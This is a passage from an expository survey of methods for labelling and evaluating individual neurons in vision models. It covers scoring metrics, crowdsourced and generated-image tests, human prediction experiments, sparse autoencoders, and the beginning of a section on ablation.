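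The correlation score, which reflects both kinds of mistake, follows from four counts. If the neuron fires on A of N images, the concept is present in C, and n images meet both conditions, the score is:

r = (N n − A C) / √(A (N − A) C (N − C))

The numerator is zero when the overlap equals what chance would produce. By chance, 10 of the 100 activating images would show a dog and about one would show a dachshund. The actual overlaps of 100 and 90 are far above chance, but the denominator is much larger for "dog" because the concept is common. For real neurons, the calculation uses the activation values instead of counting whether the neuron fired.

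Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a label on images that weren't used to find it, because the best match among thousands of candidate words may fit the original images partly by luck.

### Spoiling a correct label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues fit the methods for scoring labels from 19 studies into one scheme. Each method compares the neuron's activation on each image with whether the labeled concept is present. They tested the reliability of 18 metrics by taking labels that fit their neurons, making them less accurate in a controlled way, and checking whether the score fell.

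The missing-labels test marks the concept as absent in a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test marks the concept as present in random other images until twice as many are marked with it, which imitates a label that is too generic. The table shows both tests for an ideal neuron that fires on 100 of 10,000 images, starting from a label that fits exactly those 100.

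| Metric | Correct label | Half removed | Number doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUC, predicting activity from the label | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| AUC, predicting the label from activity | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Recall doesn't change when the label becomes too generic, and precision doesn't change when it becomes too specific. Accuracy hardly changes in either case. The AUC depends on the direction of the comparison. INVERT uses the direction in the fifth row, where removing half of the label barely lowers the AUC.

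A metric passed only if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues applied this rule to ideal neurons that fire at many different rates and to real units from vision and language models, including networks trained on ImageNet, scenes and CUB-200 bird images. The next table gives the share of real units whose score fell.

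| Metric | After removing labels | After adding labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC, predicting activity from the label | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| AUC, predicting the label from activity | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
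| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. It ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for the concept's presence varies.

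Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. In the ideal case, doubling the label adds 100 wrong images, but these are only 1% of the 9,900 images on which the neuron is inactive, so the AUC for predicting activity falls by 0.005. If the neuron fired on 10 images instead of 100, the AUC would fall by 0.0005, which is too small to count, while IoU would still drop from 1 to 0.5. When concepts are present in more than a tenth of the images, every metric except recall passes the extra-labels test.

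The same weakness affects the choice between "dog" and "dachshund". The AUC for predicting the neuron's activity is slightly higher for "dog" (0.955) than for "dachshund" (0.948), although "dachshund" is the better label. Accuracy is higher for "dachshund" than for "dog", but a label that fits no image would have an accuracy of 99%, compared with 91% for "dog".

Even correlation fails when too much of the sample comes from the inputs that activate the neuron most. Some studies, mostly of language models, draw half of their test inputs from this group and the other half at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 inputs of each kind, adding wrong labels lowered the correlation for only 60.3% of units. With so many top activations, the result is close to recall. Of 25 random images from the toy collection, only two or three would show a dog, so they would provide little evidence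 against "dog".

The researchers also replaced the random additions with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. This matters because real mistakes aren't random. A label that is too broad for a dachshund neuron adds other dogs, which may weakly activate it. They connect the two tests to familiar failures: "train" is too specific for a neuron that responds to both trains and insects, and "bird" is too generic for one that responds only to birds in flight.

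Passing both tests is a minimum requirement for a metric. Cosine similarity passes, but its value changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, even though the neuron still separates the images equally well. Correlation avoids this because it subtracts the averages first. IoU and the F1-score need a cut-off above which the neuron counts as firing, and it is hard to find one that suits every neuron.

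### Neurons whose correct label is known

The correct label for each of a classifier's output neurons is known, because the network's designers assigned each one to a class. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the metrics again using these neurons and others with known functions. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept on a list, then measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores close to 0.

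Correlation scored highest, averaging 0.88 over several models and datasets, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and IoU (0.81). Recall scored 0.67. Rank correlation scored only 0.09 because it uses just the order of the activations, and most of the images being ordered neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron much. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as IoU, even though it fails the missing-labels test. Precision misses mistakes where the label is a narrower version of the right answer, but a list of classes may contain few such labels.

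A labelling method can be tested on output neurons, whose correct labels are known, as CLIP-Dissect did with dog breeds and bird species. A high score on this test is weak evidence that the method works on hidden neurons, because training builds each output neuron around one nameable concept. For example, it pushes the "dachshund" output up on dachshunds and down on everything else. Training doesn't tie a hidden neuron to a word, so the neuron may respond to several things or to a pattern that no list of labels contains. Its moderate activations may also matter as much as its peaks.

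One ResNet-50 neuron in *Beyond Top Activations* is active on both trains and invertebrates. If a method labels it "train", we have no known correct label to compare against, so we can't tell whether the method failed or no single word would have been adequate. Poor results on output neurons probably indicate a fault in the method, but a method that does well on them may still fail on neurons like this one.

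### Measuring correlation with human raters

Measuring a hidden neuron's correlation score requires knowing which images in the probing set contain the label's concept. A rating on Mechanical Turk costs 0.4 cents, so testing one label with three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost $600. The 2026 version of *Beyond Top Activations* tested 1,000 labels for $2,160 by using only 180 images for each.

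Five methods produced labels for 100 random neurons in the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 random neurons in the last layer of a vision transformer. Both networks were trained on ImageNet. Raters saw a label and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the named thing. The researchers then compared these selections with the neuron's activations.

A random sample of 180 images would be almost useless for a rare concept. An ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so the sample would contain on average 0.18 images of it. The study instead uses importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. An image is informative if the neuron's activation and the concept's presence are both far from their averages. The concept's presence is unknown until the raters answer, so the study estimates it with the image-text model SigLIP.

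Each image's weight is then inversely proportional to its probability of being drawn. An image that was 50 times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample gets a fiftieth of the weight. Errors in SigLIP's predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. One fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over all images, so no image can get more than five times its normal weight.

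The benefit of importance sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images and no rater errors, estimates for the concepts SigLIP recognised best differed from the true correlation by 68% on average with uniform sampling and 9% with importance sampling. For concepts SigLIP recognised hardly better than chance, the difference was about 27% with both methods.

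### Correcting for rater errors

In a trial with known answers, raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If errors were equally likely on every image, 50,000 images with 50 dachshunds would yield about 38 correct selections and 11,500 false ones. A majority vote among three raters would still be wrong 13% of the time. At that error rate, the correlation for the "dachshund" label in the opening example would appear to be 0.19 instead of 0.82. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since few people would mistake a truck for a dachshund, but they show why rating errors distort the measured correlation most for rare concepts.

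The study's correction uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each image contains the concept. It combines the three ratings with a prior, the probability before anyone has looked at the image. One version uses a prior of 5% for every image, so it relies on the raters alone. The other takes the prior from SigLIP. The table shows the result for a 23% error rate.

| Raters who selected the image | Majority vote | Prior of 5% | SigLIP prior of 1% | SigLIP prior of 90% |
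|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

With a prior of 5%, two votes out of three are not enough to make the concept likely, because false selections are so common among images without it. The last two columns show how much SigLIP's estimate affects the result. If SigLIP's estimate is 1%, three votes out of three raise the probability only to 27%. One vote out of three still leaves it at 73% when the estimate is 90%. Scores that use this prior therefore combine human and machine judgement.

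In a trial, the researchers tested the whole procedure on ten neurons with fairly unambiguous concepts. With 180 images and three raters, they expect an average error of about 25% of the true correlation using the fixed prior, and about 20% using SigLIP's. The error was probably larger in the main study, where the raters agreed less. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 in the trial, but in the main study it was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the transformer labels. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated images from the trial, so careless work explains part of the disagreement. Some labels were also impossible to apply, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity".

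### Low scores for every method

The table gives average correlations for the ResNet-50 neurons. The last column comes from a separate automated test that used only SigLIP to determine whether each concept was present. That test covered all 2,048 neurons in the layer for every method except MAIA, which was too expensive to run on more than 100. Every label here names a single concept.

| Method | Majority vote | Raters, fixed prior | Raters, SigLIP prior | SigLIP alone |
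|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.241 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.190 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.153 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.140 |

Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method of weighted sums, ranks first in every column even when limited to one concept. But its correlation is only 0.18, which means that knowing whether the concept is present accounts for about 3% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Rater noise can't fully explain the low score, because the automated test has no human errors and its best result is 0.24.

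The transformer's results are similar, with Linear Explanations scoring 0.102 under the fixed prior and 0.245 under SigLIP's. A few of its neurons are much easier to describe. One seems to fire only on ibexes and mountain goats, and several had labels with correlations above 0.5. The researchers saw no scores that high in the ResNet-50. They attribute this to its neurons being active on more images and responding to several unrelated things.

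The ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks in the table. The standard errors are about 0.01, so CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect are effectively tied when only people judge. With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant in either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). With SigLIP's prior, Linear Explanations has a significant lead over every other method.

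That prior may favour Linear Explanations, which chose its labels by fitting SigLIP's judgements to the neuron's activations. A related SigLIP model then helped decide which images contained those concepts. The automated test used the same SigLIP model for both steps, although on separate images. A variant that used dataset labels instead of SigLIP's judgements scored 0.179 on the ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect. On the transformer it came second, with 0.270, so the method's lead doesn't depend entirely on SigLIP.

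The researchers also tested the labels without using correlation scores. For each class in another dataset, they found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name and measured how well it picked out images of that class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average AUC was 0.787 with Linear Explanations, 0.763 with CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 with INVERT and 0.697 with Describe-and-Dissect. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on scenes.

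The scores also changed between versions of the study. In the 2025 version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues used 90 images and two raters per image, and estimated the error rate at 13% from five neurons. Linear Explanations scored highest in both versions, but its score on the ResNet-50 fell from 0.178 to 0.126 with the fixed prior and from 0.211 to 0.180 with SigLIP's. Describe-and-Dissect fell from 0.158, well above INVERT's 0.126, to about the same level as INVERT. The averages are therefore rough estimates, and small gaps between methods mean little.

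### Why language models did not help

Oikarinen and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA did no better than simpler methods, since language models can write very accurate labels. For example, MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best label for one ResNet-50 neuron. The researchers suggest that these methods focus on high activations, which makes their labels too specific to describe the rest of the neuron's activity. They also find that the methods label some neurons well and others poorly. MAIA initially returned no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the transformer's.

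Linear Explanations plausibly succeeded because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the full range of activations rather than focus on high ones. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* likewise argues that labels drawn from extreme activations are a good approximation for many purposes but miss information at other levels. But the focus on high activations can't fully explain the poor results of the language models, because CLIP-Dissect also relies on the most activating images and did at least as well as Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA in both networks.

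The comparison also used language models from 2024. To save money, the researchers ran Describe-and-Dissect with the small Llama 3.1 8B and MAIA with GPT-4o. A newer model might be more consistent, but it would still write overly specific labels if it were given only images from the top of the neuron's activation range. Crowdsourcing may also put detailed labels at a disadvantage, because raters without expert knowledge make more mistakes on them. This would be a particular problem for birds, since a rater might not know what a malar stripe is.

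Allowing a label more than one concept improves prediction more than changing who or what writes it. In the automated test on the ResNet-50, weighted sums with an average of 4.7 concepts scored 0.377, while single concepts scored 0.241. INVERT's formulas rose from 0.187 to 0.234 with three concepts. Mu and Andreas's formulas scored only 0.140, and the version with five activation ranges scored 0.151. Oikarinen and colleagues think the methods that rely on Broden did poorly because its annotations lack the animal species that late neurons of an ImageNet classifier respond to. Those methods might do better on lower layers or on a scene classifier.

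### Testing labels on generated pictures

CoSy, which Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests a label without annotations or human raters. An image generator makes pictures from the label, and CoSy compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. It reports the difference between the average activations on the two sets and, like INVERT, an AUC. The test works for any label the generator can depict.

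Both figures are close to precision, as is the score that LINE uses to choose its labels. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 images in the opening example show dachshund puppies, and that all 20 activate the neuron. If generated pictures affect the neuron as the photographs do, "dachshund puppy" has an AUC of 0.995 and "dachshund" has 0.87. The narrower label scores higher even though it leaves out 80 of the 100 activating images and has a correlation of only 0.45, against 0.82 for "dachshund".

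Oikarinen and colleagues show that this bias follows from the set-up. The test counts an image as containing the concept only if the generator made it from that prompt. Some of the ordinary photographs will also show dachshunds, but the test counts them as images without the concept. The list of positive images is therefore incomplete, as in the missing-labels test. A metric that reacted strongly to missing labels would give correct answers low scores, so a test of this kind has to use metrics that fail the missing-labels test. The researchers conclude that these scores shouldn't be the only evidence for a label.

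LINE's labels have an AUC near 0.95 on generated pictures but very low correlations with the neurons' activations on real photographs.

### How both scores can be right

A label can have a high AUC, such as 0.95, and a low correlation even when both are measured correctly. Suppose a neuron's activations on images without the concept follow a bell curve, and its activations on images with the concept follow the same curve shifted up by 2.3 standard deviations. The AUC is then 0.95 however common the concept is, but the correlation changes with the concept's frequency.

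| Share of images with the concept | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The last row corresponds to one ImageNet class, which has 50 of the 50,000 validation images. As with INVERT's narrow vehicle formula, many other images activate the neuron strongly, and about 500 of them exceed a typical photograph of the class. The label correctly names something that raises the neuron's activation, but it accounts for very little of the neuron's activity. This matters for an explanation such as "this is a yellow warbler because it has a yellow head", because the neuron's activation on a new photograph could easily have come from one of the many other things that produce it.

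This also affects how to interpret the low scores in the crowdsourced study. If a neuron is moderately active on a large part of the probing set, no single narrow concept can correlate strongly with it, even one that raises its activation a lot. A label with a correlation of 0.1 may be wrong, or it may be correct but very incomplete, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

Generated pictures add errors of their own. The generator may draw the concept badly. It also tends to make the named object large and central, while in a photograph the object may be small or half hidden. Pooling averages over the whole image, so a neuron could respond much more strongly to the generated version. That would raise a label's AUC without making the label a better description of how the neuron behaves on photographs.

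LINE's score has a more specific problem because the method selects labels by the neuron's activation on generated pictures, which is almost how the test grades them. If the generator's picture of a phrase happens to contain a texture that activates the neuron, LINE may select that phrase, and the phrase may then score well in the test for the same reason. Testing on new pictures removes the effect of chance details in individual images, but not of tendencies that generators share. Describe-and-Dissect also uses generated pictures to choose its labels, so it has some of the same advantage. Real photographs, annotated independently of the method, are a harder test for both.

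Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two inexpensive tests. Raters can estimate recall from the images that activate the neuron, generated pictures can give an estimate of precision, and the F1-score combines the two. In the running example, the score is 0.18 for "dog", 0.33 for "dachshund puppy" and 0.82 for "dachshund". The generator's errors would still affect the precision, and the result would depend on the cut-off for firing. A second model could instead judge whether the concept is present in every image, including the ordinary photographs. This removes the problem of missing labels but adds that model's mistakes.

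## When people can tell what a neuron responds to

In crowdsourced tests, even the best labels for ResNet-50 neurons had low correlation scores. The labelling methods may have chosen the wrong words, or the neurons may respond to patterns that people wouldn't recognise under any name. Experiments without labels help to separate these explanations. Participants see images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, then predict which of two new images activates it more. Someone who can't do this with the example images is unlikely to do better with a phrase such as "yellow head". A label could still help if its author had tested the neuron on edited or generated images, because those contain information that the examples lack.

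### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe were the first such experiments on neurons inside a network. They used GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, with 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in another. In a standard trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a neuron on one side of the screen and nine that weakly activated it on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range. Participants picked the photograph that belonged with the strongly activating set, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer.

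The researchers compared two kinds of reference images, ordinary photographs from ImageNet and images synthesised for a neuron through feature visualization. This technique starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's pooled activation, under constraints that make the result look more natural. The synthesised image should contain only what drives the neuron, while a photograph also contains whatever else was in the scene.

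| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |

Without reference images, participants' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as people's prediction accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. It doesn't apply the formula to these data, but by that measure the photographs in the first experiment had a utility of about 42 percentage points and the synthetic images about 32. Participants also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic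 images.

Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did whether neurons were selected randomly or for looking interpretable. With so few participants, moderate differences could have gone unnoticed. It is still encouraging that lay people can do the task, because naming can require knowledge that matching doesn't.

These figures are upper bounds because the researchers designed the task to get the best performance they could. The share of correct answers in a two-choice task also corresponds to an AUC, which here measures how well the person can tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. Like a label's AUC, it can be high even if the person could explain little of the neuron's activity over a whole probing set, where most images fall between the two extremes.

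### Less extreme test images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) moved the task to Mechanical Turk and extended it to nine networks. They drew 84 neurons at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per neuron. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% in every network. This is lower than the 92% in the earlier experiment, but the two studies used different participants, networks and methods of sampling neurons, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

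The test images in this version were extreme. For each neuron, the researchers took the 180 most activating images from ImageNet's training set of over a million as candidates for the reference images, and the next 20 as candidates for the test. All the strongly activating test images therefore came from about the top 0.02%.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP's method, using test images from around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation but keeping the reference images at the extremes. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and continued to fall at the lower ones. With synthetic references, it was already near chance at the 99th. The neurons that people found easiest in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

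The step to the 99th percentile, which the researchers describe as small, is large in terms of rank, since more than 10,000 images now activate the neuron more strongly than the test image does. But the test image still activates it more strongly than 99% of the collection does, and the neuron would count as firing on it under the usual cut-off of 5%. People who have seen the neuron's top images are therefore poor at recognising many of the images on which it fires.

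Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the two test images have closer activations and the evidence for either answer is weaker. The moderately activating image may also show something that the reference images don't. To address this objection, Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the distribution of activations for 15 GoogLeNet neurons. Each distribution had a single smooth peak, from which they infer that the harder test images reflect the same kind of behaviour as the extreme ones. This is a weak argument, since several concepts with overlapping ranges of activation can also produce one smooth peak. Many of the images that Oikarinen and Weng sampled from below the very top were only loosely related to the label. Whichever explanation is right, a label written from the top images would leave readers with the same difficulty as these participants.

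### Network size, training, layer and selectivity

Zimmermann and colleagues chose the nine networks to find out what makes neurons easier for people to interpret. The table gives the results with photographs as references.

| Condition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) | No improvement |
| Architecture | Wider and deeper convolutional networks, a modern one and a vision transformer | Few significant differences; the newest designs scored below GoogLeNet |
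| Training data | About 1 million ImageNet photographs or 400 million web images with captions | No practically relevant difference on average |
| Robust training | A ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input | No practically relevant difference |
| Layer | Early to late | Little correlation in most networks; strong in the two CLIP networks, where later layers were easier |
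| Sparseness | How rarely a neuron is active, by location and by image | No meaningful relationship |

The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, and the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. The researchers chose enough neurons to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, which they regard as the smallest difference that matters in practice. They could have missed a real difference of a few points. Neurons did not become much easier to interpret as networks grew from 7 to 89 million weights, but today's largest vision models are far beyond that range.

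The robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than the ordinary one with synthetic references, though photographs were still far more useful. For the effect of layer in the CLIP networks, the researchers suggest that large training sets make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. But these networks also learned from captions instead of class names, so the cause could be the kind of training rather than the amount of data.

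People seem to have more trouble naming patterns such as stripes and colours than recognising them. This may explain why layer had only a weak effect elsewhere, while human-written phrases in Network Dissection did best in the fifth layer. Raters in Network Dissection judged words, and textures are hard to put into words, whereas participants in the two-choice task only have to see that two patterns look alike. Borowski and colleagues likewise found that people did well in most layers, including those whose neurons respond to stripes and colours.

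Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that neurons are easier to interpret when they are rarely active, or when their activation is concentrated in one part of the image. Their scores for single neurons are noisy. With 30 answers and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 7 percentage points. This would weaken a correlation but not hide a strong one. A neuron can be active on very few images and still respond to two unrelated things in them, so rare activity is a poor sign that a neuron responds to something specific.

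### A language model as the judge

Having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000, and current networks are much larger, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed a numerical score and checked it against Zimmermann's human data. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, to judge neurons in vision models with roughly 80 million to 5 billion weights.

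The researchers divide neurons into Rosetta neurons and all others. Two neurons from independently trained networks are Rosetta neurons if, over the same images, each is the neuron in its network that correlates most strongly with the other. The number of Rosetta neurons grows with the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%.

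For each neuron, GPT-5.4 received the 20 images that activated the neuron most, with heat maps showing where the neuron was active, and judged whether one visual feature explained them all. In larger OpenCLIP models, a larger share of Rosetta neurons passed this test and a smaller share of other neurons did. The same happened in image generators and in DINOv2, another family of vision models. The number of Rosetta neurons generally grew with model size, but it did not clearly increase in DINOv3.

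This need not contradict the human experiments. A random sample from a large network consists mostly of the second group, so average clarity can stay flat or fall while a minority of neurons becomes clearer. The two studies also barely overlap in network size, since the largest network in Zimmermann's experiment is about the size of the smallest in Dravid's. Dravid's neurons are also coordinates inside transformer layers, not channels of a convolutional network.

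GPT-5.4's judgements are only partly comparable with human answers. Dravid and colleagues tested it on randomly chosen neurons from one of the smaller OpenCLIP models. After seeing a neuron's 20 top images, it had to identify which of ten new images activated the neuron. Five were the next most activating images, and five were drawn at random from the lower half of activations. It classified 79% of the images correctly, almost the same as the human figure of 80%. But no person took the same test. The human participants had no heat maps, while GPT-5.4 had no weakly activating examples for comparison.

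The prediction test also supports the scaling result only indirectly. The result depends on whether GPT-5.4 judges a set of images to be coherent. The test does not show that GPT-5.4 could predict the responses of the same neurons it judged coherent, or that it is equally reliable for larger models. Coherence also depends on how broad a concept can be. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a concept and two if only species do. Showing GPT-5.4 more images lowered the share of neurons it judged coherent, but the gap between the two groups remained, so the gap is better supported than any particular percentage.

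### Predicting, describing and agreeing

None of the tasks so far required participants to come up with words. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) included one that did, in a study of feature visualization. Its method adjusts a synthetic image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for real images, rather than trying to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. For a neuron inside the network, the real images are the patches that activate it most. The method also weights the earlier activations by their relevance to the neuron, so that the image for a neuron that responds to an animal's ear doesn't fill up with the grass behind the animal.

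The study had 58 participants and three parts:

1. Participants saw a class name and rated how well synthetic images for that class reflected it, from 1 to 5.
2. They saw images that strongly activate an inner neuron and rated how well its synthetic images matched them, again from 1 to 5.
3. They saw a synthetic image for a class, without the name, and described it in a word or short phrase.

In the third part, the researchers used a text model to measure how close each description was to the class name. Descriptions of VITAL's images had a median similarity more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods' images, and their 5th percentile was around 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others. This is good evidence that VITAL's pictures are easier to put into words. But all the pictures in this part belonged to output neurons, which are known to have a fitting word. For inner neurons, participants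 gave only ratings. A high rating shows that two sets of pictures look alike, which people can judge without knowing what the neuron responds to.

A second study, with 42 participants, used a forced-choice task that included nine inner neurons of a ResNet-50. Participants chose correctly in 95.2% of cases with VITAL's images, 88.9% with images from MACO, the strongest earlier method for inner neurons, and 87.3% with an older standard technique. If each person saw three neurons per method, these figures correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers. Görgün and colleagues report no results for photographs as references, so it isn't clear whether VITAL's images would have beaten that baseline, which earlier synthetic images failed to do.

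People can also predict which images activate a neuron without being able to name what drives it. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to feathers. Its top images would show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. In the easy version of the task, the weakly activating image probably shows no bird, so participants could score 100% by picking the bird, even if half of them believed that the neuron responded to beaks.

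Other neurons are predictable but have no short name. One ResNet-50 neuron in the VITAL study responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs. A participant who saw both among the reference images could easily choose a dog over a truck, but no ordinary phrase covers burritos and dogs' bodies. Borowski and colleagues found that difficult neurons tended to have varied reference images or features that match no human concept. The researchers were often surprised that participants still chose correctly, and couldn't say how the participants had done it.

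People also sometimes accept a label that predicts poorly, such as "dog" for a dachshund neuron. Guo and Farrell's raters of bird neurons judged only example images, and so did the participants who helped check the scores in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). One of these scores, "clarity", measures how easily people can see the common theme in a neuron's example images, not how well they can predict its response to other images.

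People's sense of understanding a neuron only sometimes predicts whether they are right about it. In Borowski's study, participants varied widely in how intuitive they found the synthetic images, and the average rating was neutral, even though accuracy was well above chance. In Zimmermann's study, more confident answers were more often correct when the references were photographs, but with synthetic references this held for at most two networks.

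A direct test of a label would replace the reference images in the two-choice task with the label and change nothing else. The test images should come from several levels of activation, and the wrong answers should resemble the right ones. The crowdsourced correlation scores come closest to this, because raters in effect use the label to predict where the neuron is active. Those scores are low partly because the images cover the whole range of activation, while the two-choice results of 80% to 92% come from images at the extremes. Both results can therefore be correct for the same neuron.

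### Units of sparse autoencoders

If a neuron responds to burritos and dogs, a different unit of description might be easier to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's output using many more units than the layer has neurons, with only a few of them active at a time. It rebuilds the output x as a sum of directions d_j, each multiplied by the activation z_j of its unit:

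x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Yellow heads produce the output (1, 0), trucks (0, 1) and grass (0.7, 0.7), so the first neuron is active for both yellow heads and grass. An autoencoder with three units can give each concept its own direction. It could also express grass as 0.7 of "yellow head" plus 0.7 of "truck", but that takes two active units instead of one, and training favours using fewer active units.

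Such units can still help explain a prediction. In a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, a unit's contribution to a class score is its average activation times the sum, over all neurons j, of d_j times the class's weight for neuron j. If the weights for the two neurons are 1.5 and −1.0, an average activation of 1 for the grass unit contributes 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.35. However, the autoencoder's reconstruction is only approximate, and the part it leaves out also affects the score but has no label. This method also requires training the autoencoder and then labeling more units than there were neurons.

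The autoencoder may also split up a concept that people would regard as one thing. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that many visual concepts vary along several dimensions and so don't fit a single direction. GoogLeNet has a well-known set of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. The researchers found that these neurons all read from one continuous structure, in which position corresponds to the curve. The labels "curve opening left" and "curve opening upward" would each be reasonable, but they would hide this connection.

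Their alternative groups directions into blocks that switch on and off together. On artificial data with known concepts, many of them multi-dimensional, the block versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each concept, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. In a real vision model, the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. A label for a block would need to include both the concept and how it varies, for example "curve, by orientation". These results measure how well the blocks describe the network's activations, not whether people can predict or name them.

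The claim that autoencoder units are easier for people to interpret is supported more by this theory and by automatic scores than by direct comparison with neurons. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) evaluates such units automatically, using a process that includes captioning parts of images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) studies how well people can interpret large general-purpose vision models, and uses autoencoder units to avoid polysemantic neurons. It reports that how well a unit matches an annotated concept does not necessarily correspond to how well people can interpret it, so a high overlap score would not show that people can interpret an autoencoder unit either. Comparing models through these units also can't show how much easier the units are to interpret than the models' own neurons. Measuring that would require giving people the two-choice task on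 neurons and autoencoder units from the same layer, with moderately activating test images, and then asking them to name each neuron or unit.

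## What happens to predictions when a labelled neuron is removed

Someone who can predict a neuron's activation on any image still doesn't know whether the classifier uses the neuron. For example, a neuron's activation may closely match the presence of yellow heads, but its class weights may be so small that removing it changes no predictions.

### Setting a neuron to zero

The usual test is ablation, which sets the neuron's whole feature map to zero. The researcher then runs the test images again without retraining the network. In a ResNet, the zeros have to go into the block's output, because zeroing only the filter's weights leaves whatever the block's input adds to that channel.

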